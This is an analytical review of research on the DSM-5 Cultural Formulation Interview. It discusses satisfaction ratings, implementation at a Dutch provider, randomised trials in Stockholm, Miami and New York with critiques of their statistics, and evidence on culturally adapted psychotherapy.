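In the *Efficacy pilot study of the DSM-5 Cultural Formulation Interview*, three clinicians used the interview with six adolescents, aged 14 to 17, on a psychiatric ward in Norway. All six were ethnic Norwegians, so the pilot is a small test of the claim that the interview suits everyone and not only minorities. The staff had far more support than the clinicians in the field trial. They tried the questions on themselves, spent a day practising, adapted the wording to teenagers and could consult the researchers throughout. They carried out the interview faithfully, averaging 8.25 out of 10 on a checklist of good practice. They scored lowest, at 5.8, on using the patient's own name for the problem. Some adolescents described several problems at once, in descriptions too long to fit the blank in the printed questions.

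The adolescents gave their lowest score, 0.2, to the statement that the interview had encouraged them to share something important they might otherwise have kept to themselves. That is a poor result on something so close to the interview's purpose, though with six patients, one different answer could change the average considerably. Two patients found some questions uncomfortable, one because it was embarrassing to admit to having no good friends. Another wanted to see the questions in advance.

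| Study | Who gave the ratings | Utility | Feasibility | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis-Fernández and colleagues | 318 patients | 1.26 | 1.33 | 1.27 |
| | 75 clinicians | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Wallin and colleagues | 57 patients | 0.98 | 1.07 | 8.3 out of 10 |
| | 15 clinicians | 1.14 | 0.58 | 1.42 |
| *Efficacy pilot study* | 6 adolescents | 0.67 | 1.17 | 7.5 out of 10 |
| | 3 clinicians, on six interviews | 1.05 | 1.48 | 1.34 |

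The studies used different questionnaires, so small differences between the rows mean little. Overall, though, the rows show fairly clearly that people were satisfied with the interview. *A quantitative systematic review* (Kayrouz, Karin and colleagues, 2024) combined 34 estimates from five studies with 581 participants and also concluded that patients, relatives and clinicians were satisfied.

### A Dutch organisation that built the questions into its intake form

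Parnassia, the largest provider of mental health care in the Netherlands, took part in the field trial and liked the interview enough to make its questions part of every intake from 2017, whatever the patient's background. It gave each of the 16 questions its own field in the electronic patient file, offered staff an online course of about an hour, and trained supervisors to help their colleagues. It then checked how often clinicians used the interview. *Symptom vs context* (Silvius, Antezana and Ghane, 2024) gives the share as 13.2% of intakes in its summary and roughly 10% in the body of the paper. Clinicians had often recorded the answers incompletely or incorrectly.

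To find out why, they first sent a survey to 770 outpatient clinicians. Of the 150 who replied, 66.9% said they used the interview, which is much higher than its use in 13.2% of intakes would suggest. The people who replied were probably not typical. If none of the other 620 used it, only about 100 of the 770 clinicians, or 13%, did. The match with 13.2% is partly luck, because 13% is a share of clinicians, not intakes, but it shows how much a low response rate could skew the result. Some clinicians may also have counted asking a few of the questions now and then as using the interview.

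Even among these respondents, only 6.9% saw clear added value in the interview, while 45.2% saw some and 47.9% saw little or none. About 60% thought it was useful only with patients from ethnic minorities, although its designers recommend it for everyone. That belief cannot fully explain the low use. About 30% of Parnassia's patients have an immigration background, so clinicians who reserved the interview for them would still have used it more than twice as often as they did.

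Part of the problem was that staff didn't know enough about the interview. Nearly a third of respondents said nobody had told them about it, and only about 40% had taken the online course. Parnassia had kept the course optional because compulsory training would be expensive, might clash with other courses and could put staff off. Some managers thought an intake was for matching symptoms to a diagnosis and did not support the interview, and others were busy introducing DSM-5 itself.

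In longer conversations with Silvius and colleagues, many clinicians said that when they used the interview, they read the questions out one after another and felt they lost touch with the patient. "The CFI feels like a checklist to me," one said. Junior psychologists, whose training had been mostly about symptoms, carried out many of the intakes. One clinician who saw people for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder did not know how to use the answers in treatment. The 16 fields in the patient file made the answers easy to find later, but they may also have encouraged clinicians to treat the interview as a form to fill in.

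The second study looked at the written records of 112 intakes by ten clinicians. Reviewers gave each part of the interview 2 points if the file covered all its questions, 1 if it covered some, and 0 if it was unclear or contained nothing relevant. Clinicians who rated themselves higher on a checklist of cultural competence tended to leave fuller records (correlation 0.35). Records were also fuller for unemployed patients, perhaps because unemployment prompted clinicians to ask about other difficulties.

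Silvius and colleagues think this challenges the hope that the interview would itself change how clinicians work. They think it most helps clinicians who already have the skills, and that organisations should teach those skills more broadly instead of relying on the 16 questions. This is plausible, but the evidence is limited. With only ten clinicians, one or two unusual ones could produce the correlation. Competence explained just 4% of the variation in the records after the researchers adjusted for the patients' circumstances and the clinician's age. A sparse record may also come from a good conversation that the clinician had no time to write up.

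The Dutch figures are compatible with the field trial because the conditions were different. Clinicians in the field trial asked each question at least 87% of the time, but they had volunteered, had practised with a coach and knew that researchers were recording them. At Parnassia, thousands of people had an instruction, an optional course and a busy schedule. The field trial is therefore the better guide to what clinicians can do with help, while Parnassia is the better guide to what they are likely to do with little help.

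### Why approval does not show benefit

Patients who have just spent 20 minutes with an attentive listener will probably praise the interview, but they might have praised an ordinary conversation of the same length. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the praise is due to the 16 questions. In the field trial, patients filled in the questionnaire only after the diagnostic assessment, and Lewis-Fernández and colleagues admit that some may not have distinguished the interview from the assessment. Some may also have been polite, because patients rating a first interview are about to need the interviewer's help. Wallin and colleagues suggest that this dependence is one reason why half of their patients never returned the form.

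Even sincere satisfaction is also weak evidence of better health. At the shrine in Taiwan, one person called the treatment effective after becoming markedly worse. The word "efficacy" in the Norwegian pilot's title is misleading for the same reason. In medicine it normally means that a treatment works under controlled conditions, but the researchers defined it as feasibility, acceptability and clinical utility, which they measured with ratings and interviews.

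Opinions of the interview can change after the first day, too. One of the Norwegian clinicians got little out of an interview at the time, but later read the transcript and saw that the adolescent had managed to say important and difficult things about school. Shortly before they left the ward, some of the adolescents could not recall what they had said or tell whether anyone had used it.

Supporters mainly hope the interview will lead to more accurate diagnoses, treatments that patients stick to and, eventually, better health. None of these can be seen at the end of a first appointment. Clinicians can report feeling more confident in a diagnosis, though those in Stockholm and Norway gave that statement some of their lowest ratings, and a confident clinician may still be wrong. To learn whether the interview helps, researchers have to compare patients who had it with similar patients who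 had an ordinary assessment. Wallin, Galanti and colleagues (2022) did this in *Impact on routine psychiatric diagnostic practice*, the randomised trial that produced the Stockholm ratings.

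## Does the interview change diagnosis, trust or treatment?

Every new patient at the three Stockholm clinics should get the same assessment. Staff take a history, conduct a structured diagnostic interview, rate how severe the illness is and give out three screening questionnaires. A psychiatrist, or occasionally a psychologist, then decides on a diagnosis. Wallin, Galanti and colleagues randomly assigned patients to this assessment alone or with the 16 questions added. They expected the added questions to lead to more diagnoses of depression and anxiety, more patients with several diagnoses and fewer patients without a definite diagnosis.

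### Depression diagnoses in Stockholm

Of the 134 patients in the interview group, 45 (33.6%) received a diagnosis of depression, compared with 34 of the 122 (27.9%) in the other group. The diagnosis was 20% more common with the interview (a prevalence ratio of 1.20). Groups of this size could easily differ that much by chance, and the researchers' 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.83 to 1.75.

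The interval follows from the four counts. The natural logarithm of the ratio has a standard error of

√(1/45 − 1/134 + 1/34 − 1/122) ≈ 0.19

The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.83 to 1.75, found by going 1.96 standard errors either side of the logarithm of 1.20 and converting back. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true ratio. More loosely, the interval contains the ratios that fit the data reasonably well, which in Stockholm range from 17% fewer depression diagnoses to 75% more. Because the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, the result is not statistically significant. The trial was too small to distinguish no effect from a large one, such as a ratio of 1.5, which is also in the interval. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one in Stockholm, researchers would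 need about 1,000 patients in each group.

Wallin and colleagues made the same comparison for four outcomes, first in all patients and then separately by native language. Their twelve prevalence ratios, with 95% intervals in brackets, were:

| Outcome | All patients | Native Swedish speakers | Other native languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 1.20 (0.83–1.75) | 0.88 (0.53–1.46) | 1.61 (0.91–2.86) |
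| Anxiety disorder | 0.99 (0.67–1.46) | 1.18 (0.71–1.95) | 0.81 (0.42–1.57) |
| More than one diagnosis | 0.85 (0.53–1.35) | 0.39 (0.18–0.82) | 1.70 (0.85–3.40) |
| No definite diagnosis yet | 1.13 (0.74–1.73) | 1.05 (0.53–2.06) | 1.32 (0.70–2.51) |

Only one of the twelve intervals excludes 1, and that result goes against the prediction. Among native Swedish speakers, 11.4% of those in the interview group received more than one diagnosis, compared with 29.4% of the others. One significant result out of twelve is unremarkable. If the interview had no effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would be significant 46% of the time (1 − 0.95¹²), though this figure is only a rough guide because the comparisons overlap.

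The researchers put more weight on the patients whose native language was not Swedish. Of these, 42.1% of those assigned to the interview were diagnosed with depression, compared with 26.1% of the others. They suggest that the open questions helped these patients describe their situation in more detail, which helped clinicians recognise depression that did not match the textbook description. This is plausible, but the interval includes 1, so the difference could be due to chance. Anxiety diagnoses were less common among patients assigned to the interview, which the researchers cannot explain.

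The best sign that the interview works differently in the two language groups is that multiple diagnoses became more common in one group and less common in the other. If the interview had the same effect on both groups, a contrast this wide would appear in about one trial in 200. Across four outcomes, the chance of at least one contrast this wide is closer to one in 50. The difference is therefore worth testing again in a trial that names this outcome in advance.

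Even a clear rise in diagnoses would not show that the diagnoses were correct. Wallin and colleagues write of "improved identification" of depression, but nobody independently re-examined the patients or followed them up to check the diagnoses. The two groups had the same median score, 16, on the depression questionnaire, so they were probably about equally depressed to begin with. The interview may have helped clinicians find depression they would otherwise have missed, or it may have led them to diagnose it in people who were unhappy for good reason.

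The trial also tested the interview in a rather weak form. The staff who asked the 16 questions never made the final diagnosis. They wrote the answers in the patient's record, where a psychiatrist with no training in the interview may or may not have read them. Wallin and colleagues do not know how much weight the psychiatrists gave the answers. The clinics' staff were also used to patients from many countries and may already have been asking some of the same things.

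### The 545 patients who dropped out of the count

The Stockholm trial randomly assigned 801 people, 385 to the interview and 416 to the usual assessment, but the analysis includes only 134 of the first group (35%) and 122 of the second (29%). Wallin and colleagues nonetheless call it an intention-to-treat analysis, in which researchers count everyone in their assigned group, including people who never received the treatment. The rule exists because random assignment makes the groups similar on average, even in ways nobody measured. If people are left out for reasons connected with their group, the groups may no longer be similar.

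Enrolment could have made the two groups differ in this trial. A clinical team randomly assigned patients to groups using referral letters, before the patients had come to the clinic. Some patients never turned up, some turned out to be unsuitable, and staff never asked many of the others for consent. Few patients refused. Patients did not know their group when staff asked them, but the staff did, because each group had its own clinicians. Enrolling a patient meant asking 16 extra questions in the interview group but not in the other group. This gave a clinician in the interview group who was running late a reason not to enrol a patient who needed a lot of time.

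Nobody knows whether clinicians acted on this, but the remaining groups differed in schooling: 18.7% of the interview group had no more than elementary schooling, compared with 32.0% of the other group. The analysis is therefore "intention-to-treat" only for the 256 people who remained, and the interview's effect across all 801 people who were randomized is unknown.

It is also hard to check which analyses the researchers had planned. They registered the trial in July 2019, two years after the last visits it covers. The entry in ISRCTN, a public trial registry, lists no protocol or statistical analysis plan. The division by native language is sensible, but readers have to trust that the researchers chose it before seeing the results.

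### What a study without a control group can show

A mistaken diagnosis of psychosis can do more harm than a missed second diagnosis. Someone who hears a dead relative's voice while grieving may end up taking antipsychotic drugs for years. Before the 16-question interview existed, Adeponle, Thombs and colleagues studied uncertain diagnoses of psychosis in patients from a range of ethnic and cultural backgrounds (*Using the cultural formulation to resolve uncertainty*, 2012). The patients had a cultural consultation, in which specialists reassess a patient for the referring clinician. Some diagnoses of psychosis changed as a result, and Wallin and colleagues note that the effects differed between groups of patients.

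A study of this kind can show that specialists who ask about culture often disagree with the original diagnosis, and for which patients they disagree most. If they rarely disagreed, there would be little point in a trial. But the study can't show that the questions about culture caused the changes in diagnosis. Any second specialist with plenty of time would revise some diagnoses, symptoms change between appointments, and clinicians tend to refer patients whose diagnosis they already doubt. Suppose a consultation service revised 30 out of 100 diagnoses of psychosis. If an ordinary second opinion would have revised 25, the questions about culture would account for only five.

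A revision also doesn't prove that the new diagnosis is better. To test this, researchers could give half of the patients the cultural interview and the other half an equally long second opinion without the cultural questions, then follow both groups for a few years to see who developed further psychotic episodes.

In *A different lens on diagnosis*, Claus, Sabbe and colleagues (2025) evaluated what the interview adds to the diagnosis of asylum seekers. Diagnoses shifted towards stress-related disorders and away from other common categories. That fits what asylum seekers in Belgium told their interviewers about reception centres and the fear of deportation. But clinicians who have just spent 20 minutes hearing about stress are likely to think of a stress-related disorder, whether or not it is the right diagnosis.

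### Trust and dropout among families in Miami

The most encouraging results come from a trial in Miami that followed families beyond the first appointment. In the doctoral dissertation *Improving Satisfaction, Engagement and Clinical Outcomes Among Traditionally Underserved Children*, Sanchez (2020) studied 89 families who were about to begin parent-child interaction therapy for a child aged two to seven with behaviour problems. In this therapy, parents first practise giving their child positive attention and then learn to set limits. Treatment ends when the parents have mastered the skills and the child's behaviour has improved enough, which took about 24 weeks on average. Thirty-nine families were randomly assigned to the interview plus the usual assessment, and 50 to the usual assessment alone. Therapists asked the parent or other caregiver the 16 interview questions about the child's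 problem.

The same four therapists assessed and treated families in both groups, so better therapists in one group cannot explain the results. But therapists trained in the interview could have started using its questions with everybody. Sanchez had raters check the recordings, and they found that therapists asked about 80% of the interview's questions in the interview group and only 2% in the other. The therapists knew which families had had the interview, though, and may have tried harder with them.

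Caregivers rated their trust that the therapist could deal with their problem on a scale from 1 to 5, averaging 4.59 with the interview and 4.40 without it. After Sanchez adjusted for other differences between the groups, the gap grew to 0.45, or about half a standard deviation. If the interview had no effect, a gap at least this large would have a 3% chance of occurring (p = .03). Therapists also felt they better understood the values of families in the interview group. One described a guarded father who opened up at the last question, about misunderstandings between patients and providers, and then went "on and on". Another found it very hard to get some families to answer the interview questions.

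Sanchez's most striking result concerns dropout, which is very common in this kind of treatment. The dissertation reports an odds ratio of 3.46 for completing treatment (p = .046). With the interview, 22 families stayed and 17 dropped out, so the odds of completion were 22/17, or 1.29. Without it, 22 stayed and 28 dropped out, for odds of 0.79. The ratio of these odds is 1.65, less than half the published figure. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 3.8, so the raw counts do not show a reliable difference.

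The figure rises to 3.46 after adjustment for the clinic, the length of the assessment, housing problems, the caregiver's race and ethnicity, the language of treatment and involvement with child welfare services. Some adjustment was reasonable, because chance had left the groups uneven. But Sanchez chose most of these variables because the groups differed on them, and another researcher could have chosen others. The p-value is so close to the usual limit of .05 that a slightly different choice might have made the result statistically insignificant. The adjusted model also gives a 78.8% probability of completing treatment with the interview and 51.5% without it, while the shares of families who actually stayed were 56% and 44%.

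### Could the extra time explain it?

Assessments with the interview took about 11 minutes longer (2 hours 19 minutes instead of 2 hours 8 minutes). Sanchez controlled for assessment length in every comparison between the groups, and the differences in trust and dropout remained. This makes it less likely that caregivers stayed in treatment simply because they received 11 more minutes of friendly attention.

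Adjusting for the total length of the assessment doesn't settle the question, because the total included consent forms and questionnaires for other purposes. Eleven minutes of paperwork are unlikely to build as much trust as eleven minutes of talking about one's child. The adjustment also compares families whose assessments were equally long, but a usual assessment may have lasted as long as one with the interview because the family was unusually talkative or had unusually serious problems. A better test would give the families without the interview an equally long conversation about something else, such as the child's interests or the family's daily routine. None of the trials has done this.

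During their training, therapists also discussed how to use the answers to plan treatment and to keep families who seemed likely to drop out. One therapist said she returned to a family's worries about immigration in later sessions. If the effect on dropout is real, it may be due as much to how therapists used the answers as to the questions.

Families in the interview group stayed longer, but children's behaviour improved at about the same rate in both groups, and parents took about as long to learn the skills. Families in the interview group also completed less of their homework, 53% compared with 63%, although this difference could be due to chance.

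Sanchez also tested whether the interview worked better for families who felt more stigma about mental health care, had a stronger ethnic identity or were under more daily stress. Children in high-stigma families improved more with the interview, while those in low-stigma families improved more without it. This could be because a parent who fears that the neighbours will think her daughter is crazy has more to gain from being asked about it. But the dissertation reports 39 tests of this sort, and two were significant, about as many as would be expected by chance. The stigma result has a p-value of .001, which is lower than chance usually produces, so it deserves another trial more than the others do.

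### One trial, two sets of findings

Two years later, Sanchez, Jent and colleagues (2022), in *Person-Centered Cultural Assessment Can Improve Child Mental Health Service Engagement and Outcomes*, published the trial as a journal article. The summary of the article gives a noticeably different account of the same 89 families:

| | Dissertation (2020) | Summary of the article (2022) |
|---|---|---|
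| Feeling understood | No significant difference in how well caregivers felt the therapist understood their problems (p = .54) or values (p = .07) | Caregivers in the interview group felt better understood |
| Trust | Higher with the interview | Not mentioned |
| Completion | More families completed the whole treatment | More families completed the first phase |
| Stigma | Changed the interview's effect on children's behaviour | Not mentioned |
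| Families served in Spanish | No separate results | Better attendance, more homework and a better response to treatment with the interview |

Researchers often reanalyse a dissertation before publishing it, and the later analysis may well be better. The dissertation and the article both favour the interview, but their specific findings seem to depend on how the researchers handled the data, so none of them is very secure. They also define completion differently. Of the 89 families, 48 finished the first phase and only 40 finished both, so a parent could count as a success in the article and still leave before learning how to discipline the child.

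The results for families served in Spanish are the most interesting but the least certain. According to the dissertation, there were 29 such families and only eight had the interview, so one or two unusually committed families could account for much of the difference. Homework completion across the trial was lower with the interview, so if it was higher among Spanish-speaking families, the drop among English-speaking families was probably larger than the overall drop.

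In both Stockholm and Miami, the effects were larger among people who did not speak the majority language, though perhaps for different reasons. In Stockholm, many of these patients had to describe their troubles in a second language. In Miami, three of the four therapists spoke Spanish and used the official Spanish translation, so any benefit probably came from the subjects the interview raised. A trial could test the effect in these patients directly by enrolling only people from a language minority, and enough of them to give a clear answer.

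### The Engagement Aid in New York

For *Implementing the Cultural Formulation Interview in a Community Clinic*, Aggarwal, Chen and colleagues (2021) asked patients, clinicians and administrators about the interview at Flushing Hospital Medical Center, a community hospital in Queens, one of the most diverse parts of New York. All of them objected that the interview took time and came with no instructions for using the answers. The researchers responded with the CFI–Engagement Aid, which spreads the work over a patient's first three appointments.

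At the first appointment, the clinician conducts the interview before taking a history, then explains the treatment plan and asks for the patient's opinion of it. At the second, the clinician asks what worries the patient about the recommended treatment, how long and how often the patient would like to come, and what changes would show that it had worked. At the third, the clinician asks how things are going, what has got in the way and what more the clinic can do. Each clinician adjusts the plan and writes the patient's preferences in the chart for the next clinician.

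After trying the aid with nine patients, eight of whom stayed in treatment, the researchers ran a small randomised trial with 18 patients assigned to the aid and 18 to usual treatment. After the first appointment, patients rated their trust in the clinician from 0 to 10. The average was 8.7 with the aid and 7.1 without it. This difference was significant (p = .029), but its 95% confidence interval was wide, from about 0.2 to 3.0 points. Three longer scales, on communication, discrimination, and experiences that lead people to trust or distrust a clinician, showed no significant difference. The result on the last scale casts some doubt on the main finding, because the experiences it covers should help explain a higher trust rating. The trial was too small to settle the matter, since detecting a difference as small as the one on that scale would have required at least 326 patients.

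The difference may also come from the clinicians. Patients were assigned to groups at random, but clinicians chose their group, and those who volunteer to learn a new way of talking to patients may already be better at gaining their trust. Each group had only two social workers and one psychiatrist. Social workers handle the first appointment at this clinic, so the ratings probably concern just two people in each group, and one especially warm social worker could have produced the whole difference. Patients gave their ratings before the second and third appointments, so the result can only reflect the interview and the first discussion of the plan, not the rest of the aid.

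The researchers designed the aid to keep patients coming back, but the trial found very little evidence that it did. Two patients with the aid and four without it stopped treatment by the third appointment. If six of the 36 patients were going to leave anyway, chance alone would split them at least this unevenly about two times in three. Two months later, 12 patients from each group were still attending. The clinic paid every patient $30 a session to complete the study's questionnaires, which may have kept some people in both groups from leaving. Aggarwal, Chen and colleagues present the trial mainly as a test of whether a community clinic can use the aid, and it does show that one can. But the highlights printed above the article also include the claim that the interview "improved treatment retention", which the results do not support.

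### The working alliance

Trust is one part of the *working alliance*, the bond between client and clinician together with their agreement on goals and tasks. Trials so far have not shown that the interview strengthens this alliance. It ought to help with every part of it, since it asks patients what the problem is, what they want and whether they fear a misunderstanding. *EPA guidance on cultural competence training* calls the interview a "vital element" in avoiding mistrust and building a strong alliance.

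In Miami, neither caregivers nor therapists reported a better alliance when the interview was used, either halfway through treatment or at the end. Sanchez suggests that the questionnaire left no room for improvement. Caregivers in both groups averaged about 60 out of a possible 60 at the end of treatment. Only families still in treatment rated the alliance by then, and those with the worst alliance had probably left.

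Brand, Groen and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of the cultural formulation interview on therapeutic working alliance*, planned a trial at four centres in the Netherlands to test whether the interview strengthens the alliance between patient and clinician. They would enrol 164 new outpatients who were migrants or the children of migrants, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. Patients would rate the alliance after the fifth session and the clinician's empathy after the first and fifth. The researchers could then examine whether patients who had the interview felt better understood, and whether feeling understood strengthened the alliance.

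The researchers acknowledged one weakness in the plan. The same clinicians were to treat both groups, and they had to avoid the interview's questions with half of their patients. Clinicians who have learned to ask patients what they think caused their problem find it hard to stop. Any slips would make the groups more alike and hide part of the effect.

Data collection was due to run from June 2023 to June 2024, but *Recruitment issues in a multicenter randomized controlled trial* (2024) describes many problems with recruitment. Months of advertising for a principal investigator brought in one applicant. The board of one centre withdrew its approval, and managers elsewhere worried about unpaid hours. Clinicians had long waiting lists but few new patients, and nobody could be trained when the only trainer was unavailable. Some patients suspected that researchers and clinicians would share what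 they said. Others lost their place in treatment when their migration status changed. By December 2026, no results on the alliance had appeared.

A trial with children in Stockholm also had too few participants. Viksten Assel, Åhlén and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating the DSM-5 Cultural Formulation Interview in the child mental health assessment*, needed 248 participants from four primary care services but had only 57 when they stopped after 18 months. They found no difference between the groups in the working alliance or in how credible parents found the treatment. Children in the interview group had fewer symptoms of anxiety and depression and a better quality of life. But the study was quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed from the start, and the researchers had limited measurements from before treatment to check this. They advise caution about the result.

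These failures reflect the demands of the interview as well as those of research. The trials needed busy clinicians to spend extra time on new patients and to explain a study to people who often had good reasons to be wary of officials. Clinics where this is easy are probably not typical, and the trials that finished were mostly small, with a few well-supported clinicians.

| Trial | People analysed | Differences in favour of the interview | No clear difference | Main reason for caution |
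|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm, adults | 256 patients | None that was significant | Depression, anxiety, delayed diagnosis | 545 of the 801 people in the lottery are missing |
| Miami | 89 families | Trust, completion of treatment | Alliance, homework, children's behaviour | Completion depends on statistical adjustment, and the two publications differ |
| New York | 36 patients | Trust | Communication, discrimination, retention | Three clinicians in each group, who chose their group |
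| Netherlands | No results published | – | – | Recruitment problems |
| Stockholm, children | 57 children | Symptoms, quality of life | Alliance, credibility of treatment | Not fully randomised, and stopped early |

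## Does asking help if nobody acts on the answer?

An interview could help patients even if nobody acts on their answers, because being asked about their lives and listened to may make them trust a clinic and come back. The answers may also lead the clinician to change the treatment, as when Teresa's clinic gave her individual sessions instead of a place in the women's group. That requires someone who reads the answers and knows what to do about them.

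The trials so far don't separate the effect of asking from the effect of acting on the answers. In Miami and New York, clinicians asked the questions and also learned to use the answers, so either could explain the gains in trust. The Stockholm trial accidentally came close to separating the two, because the psychiatrists who made the diagnoses may never have read the answers. But the researchers compared diagnoses, not patients' feelings about the clinic. For their Dutch trial, Brand and colleagues chose the working alliance and the clinician's empathy as outcomes, which have more to do with feeling heard than with changes in treatment.

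A trial with three groups could separate the effect of being asked from the effect of having the answers used. The first group would have the usual assessment and a friendly conversation about something else. The second would answer the 16 questions, but staff would seal the answers and open them only if a patient was in danger. The third would answer the same questions, and the treating clinician would receive the answers and write down what to change. If the second group trusted the clinic more than the first, being asked would have helped by itself. If the third group did better still, using the answers would have helped too. The second group might even do worst, since it is dispiriting to tell a stranger about your mother's funeral and then meet a clinician who doesn't know about it.

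Such a trial would need about 175 patients in each of three groups, 525 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between any two groups. The Dutch researchers struggled to find 164. A cheaper first step would be to have clinicians write a treatment plan before reading the answers and another afterwards. The number of changes would show whether the answers affect care, though not whether patients benefit.

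### What clinicians do with the answers

The available evidence comes mostly from clinicians' own accounts. *Culture hidden in plain sight* (Deshmukh, Lakhani and Paralikar, 2026) reanalysed clinicians' comments on the interview from ten papers, six from the field trial and four from later studies. It gives the total as 128 clinicians in nine countries, although the figures in its table add up to 126. It sorted the comments into ten themes, seven of which appeared in both the field trial and the later studies. Most of the complaints therefore outlasted the revision of the questions.

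Clinicians in these papers gathered plenty of information about families, jobs and money, but many did not consider it cultural. One American clinician complained, "I'm not hearing themes of race, ethnicity, culture, religion". Danish clinicians felt they understood their migrant patients' experiences far better, but found it hard to turn this understanding into a diagnosis. Some Dutch clinicians thought the answers were useful for personality disorders but not for anxiety, depression or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Clinicians in Sweden had more success, and used the answers to work out what treatment patients preferred, whether they were likely to stick to a plan and who could support them.

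Deshmukh and colleagues think the main problem is that clinicians define culture too narrowly. They propose a definition that includes work, financial status, political affiliation and a person's role in the family. This would help in some cases, such as their example of a patient who feels guilty about being unable to support his family. A clinician who records only "money worries" may miss the duty he feels as a son or husband and recommend a treatment he finds selfish.

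But a definition this broad covers nearly everything about a person, so a clinician cannot use it to decide which answers matter. Whether an answer is called cultural is often unimportant anyway. A clinician who learns that a patient cannot afford the bus and arranges a travel voucher has acted on the answer either way. *EPA guidance on cultural competence training* describes services where social workers ask about such obstacles and can refer patients for transport vouchers, housing, food stamps or job training. Clinicians and language models can both have information without knowing how to use it, which seems to be a more serious problem here than lacking the information.

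The evidence for this gap is only suggestive. Deshmukh and colleagues did not try to find every study, and they had only the comments that earlier researchers chose to publish. Some papers contained little more than a short summary. Two of the three researchers had also worked on the Indian papers in their sample and helped develop another interview, which ends with a summary of what the answers imply for diagnosis and care. They report that clinicians rated this interview more highly for treatment planning, but acknowledge that it still needs independent testing.

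Deshmukh and colleagues report that Aggarwal's 2024 review, *The cultural formulation interview in case formulations*, examined twelve studies of how clinicians used the answers in diagnosis and treatment planning, and that ten of them reported that the interview helped with at least one such task. This is a weak standard, because a study would count even if the interview only made clinicians a little surer of a diagnosis and left the treatment unchanged. Aggarwal also found that clinicians had published fewer cultural formulations of individual cases since the interview appeared than before it. Journals may have become less interested in case reports, but the manual also gives no method for turning answers into a plan, so a clinician who has never seen it done may not know where to start.

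Training could fill this gap, but most courses are poorly designed for it. Chu and colleagues, in one of the 15 reviews that the European guidance draws on, looked at 37 training programmes for mental health staff. They found that 89.2% used lectures, while only 16.2% included clinical experience and 13.5% had someone demonstrate the skills. Another of the reviews, which covered 14 studies, found that active methods such as video demonstrations and case discussions, or a mixture of methods, worked better than reading and lectures alone.

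Researchers also tend to put too little emphasis on measuring skills. In Chu's review, 89.2% of the programmes assessed trainees' attitudes and 81.1% their knowledge, but only 67.6% assessed their skills. A clinician can finish a course with good attitudes and still not know how to plan treatment for a man who blames his problems on a curse. The guidance recommends continuing supervision, and mentions seminars in which staff from several professions discuss a case together. These come closer to teaching the skill that clinicians in the ten papers lacked.

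### Five steps from answer to plan

In *Enhancing the Responsiveness of Family-Based CBT Through Culturally Informed Case Conceptualization*, Sanchez, Comer and LaRoche (2022) write that a cultural assessment is not sufficient by itself, because the therapist also has to use what it reveals. Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) helps people change the thoughts and habits that keep a problem going. Before starting it, a therapist writes a case conceptualisation, which is a working theory of how the patient's problems arose and what maintains them. Sanchez and colleagues work out where the answers to the 16 questions belong in a five-step method for doing this, which Christon and colleagues published in 2015.

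| Step | What the therapist does | Interview questions used |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the problems | Lists the problems and their possible causes, using rating scales and the family's own words | 1–4 and 8 |
| 2. Diagnose | Compares the symptoms with the diagnostic criteria, and considers whether the behaviour is normal or even protective where the patient lives | 1–3 |
| 3. Explain | Draws a diagram of what causes and maintains each problem, then revises it with the family | 1–5, 7, 9 and 10 |
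| 4. Plan | Agrees goals with the family, chooses a treatment with good research support and adjusts it | All, especially 6 and 11–16 |
| 5. Monitor | Tracks progress and revises the theory or the plan | None in particular, but the therapist keeps asking |

Their example is Mónica, a 17-year-old who came to a clinic with her mother after a suicide attempt. She had survived a sexual assault a year and a half earlier. Her mother, a hospital janitor from Peru, described the problem as *falta de respeto*, a lack of respect. Mónica said she was "mentally unhealthy and lonely". The therapist used both descriptions from then on and avoided words like "oppositionality".

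The mother's answers on a rating scale suggested that Mónica had serious conduct problems. But Mónica had explained that she hid her feelings from her family because she thought they would not understand and she worried about getting into trouble. She had also said that she smoked marijuana to feel calmer. The therapist concluded that anxiety explained the behaviour better, and diagnosed social anxiety disorder, depression and post-traumatic stress disorder. The diagram showed the conflict with her mother both as a problem and as something that kept the other problems going.

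The family agreed to a form of CBT for trauma that had helped Latino teenagers in earlier studies. The therapist held sessions on the mother's only day off. A previous therapist had told the mother things Mónica wanted to keep private, so the new one agreed with both of them in advance what would stay confidential. Activities to lift Mónica's mood nearly always involved a relative, such as cooking with her mother or looking after her nephews. When the weekly ratings showed relaxation exercises were not working, the therapist added mindfulness, and later brought forward the sessions in which mother and daughter talked about their feelings. By the end, Mónica's symptoms had fallen below the clinical thresholds and she was passing her classes.

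One success cannot show that the procedure works, and the standard therapy might have helped Mónica just as much. Some of the most useful discoveries also came well after the interview. The therapist learned only during treatment that Mónica found emotions harder to express in Spanish, but that her mother would take Spanish as a sign of respect. They began in English and worked up to Spanish.

Sanchez and colleagues also interpret the answers using research on Latino families, including the high value that many place on family ties. This brings back some of the risk of the trait list, although the therapist asked first and went over the conceptualisation with the family. The advantage of the procedure is that anyone reading the notes can see which answer led to which change, and researchers could count such changes in a trial.

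### Adapting the treatment in advance

*Cultural adaptation* means changing a treatment in advance to suit a group, rather than asking each person. Researchers might translate the manual, replace its examples, involve relatives or change how the therapist explains the illness. Far more trials have tested this approach than have tested the interview.

Benish, Quintana and Wampold combined such trials in *Culturally adapted psychotherapy and the legitimacy of myth* (2011). They expressed the results as *d*, the difference between the average outcomes of two groups divided by the standard deviation:

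*d* = (average with the adapted treatment − average with the comparison) ÷ standard deviation

In a demanding comparison, adapted psychotherapies outperformed genuine but unadapted ones by *d* = 0.32 on the main measures of psychological functioning. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average client in adapted therapy did better than about 63% of clients in unadapted therapy. The same meta-analysis found an advantage of 0.41 over a mixture of alternatives across 59 studies, according to a table in *A two-way street*, a review of research on adapting treatments and bringing them into use.

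Benish and colleagues then looked for features that went with a larger benefit and found only one, which they called adaptation of the "illness myth". They use "myth" to mean the explanation a therapy offers for the problem, whether or not it is true. For a client who blames worn-out nerves, for example, a therapist might present breathing exercises as a way to rest the nerves instead of a way to correct anxious thoughts. Therapies that fitted their explanation to the client's explanatory model had an extra advantage of *d* = 0.21. This is the best evidence that explanatory models matter for treatment.

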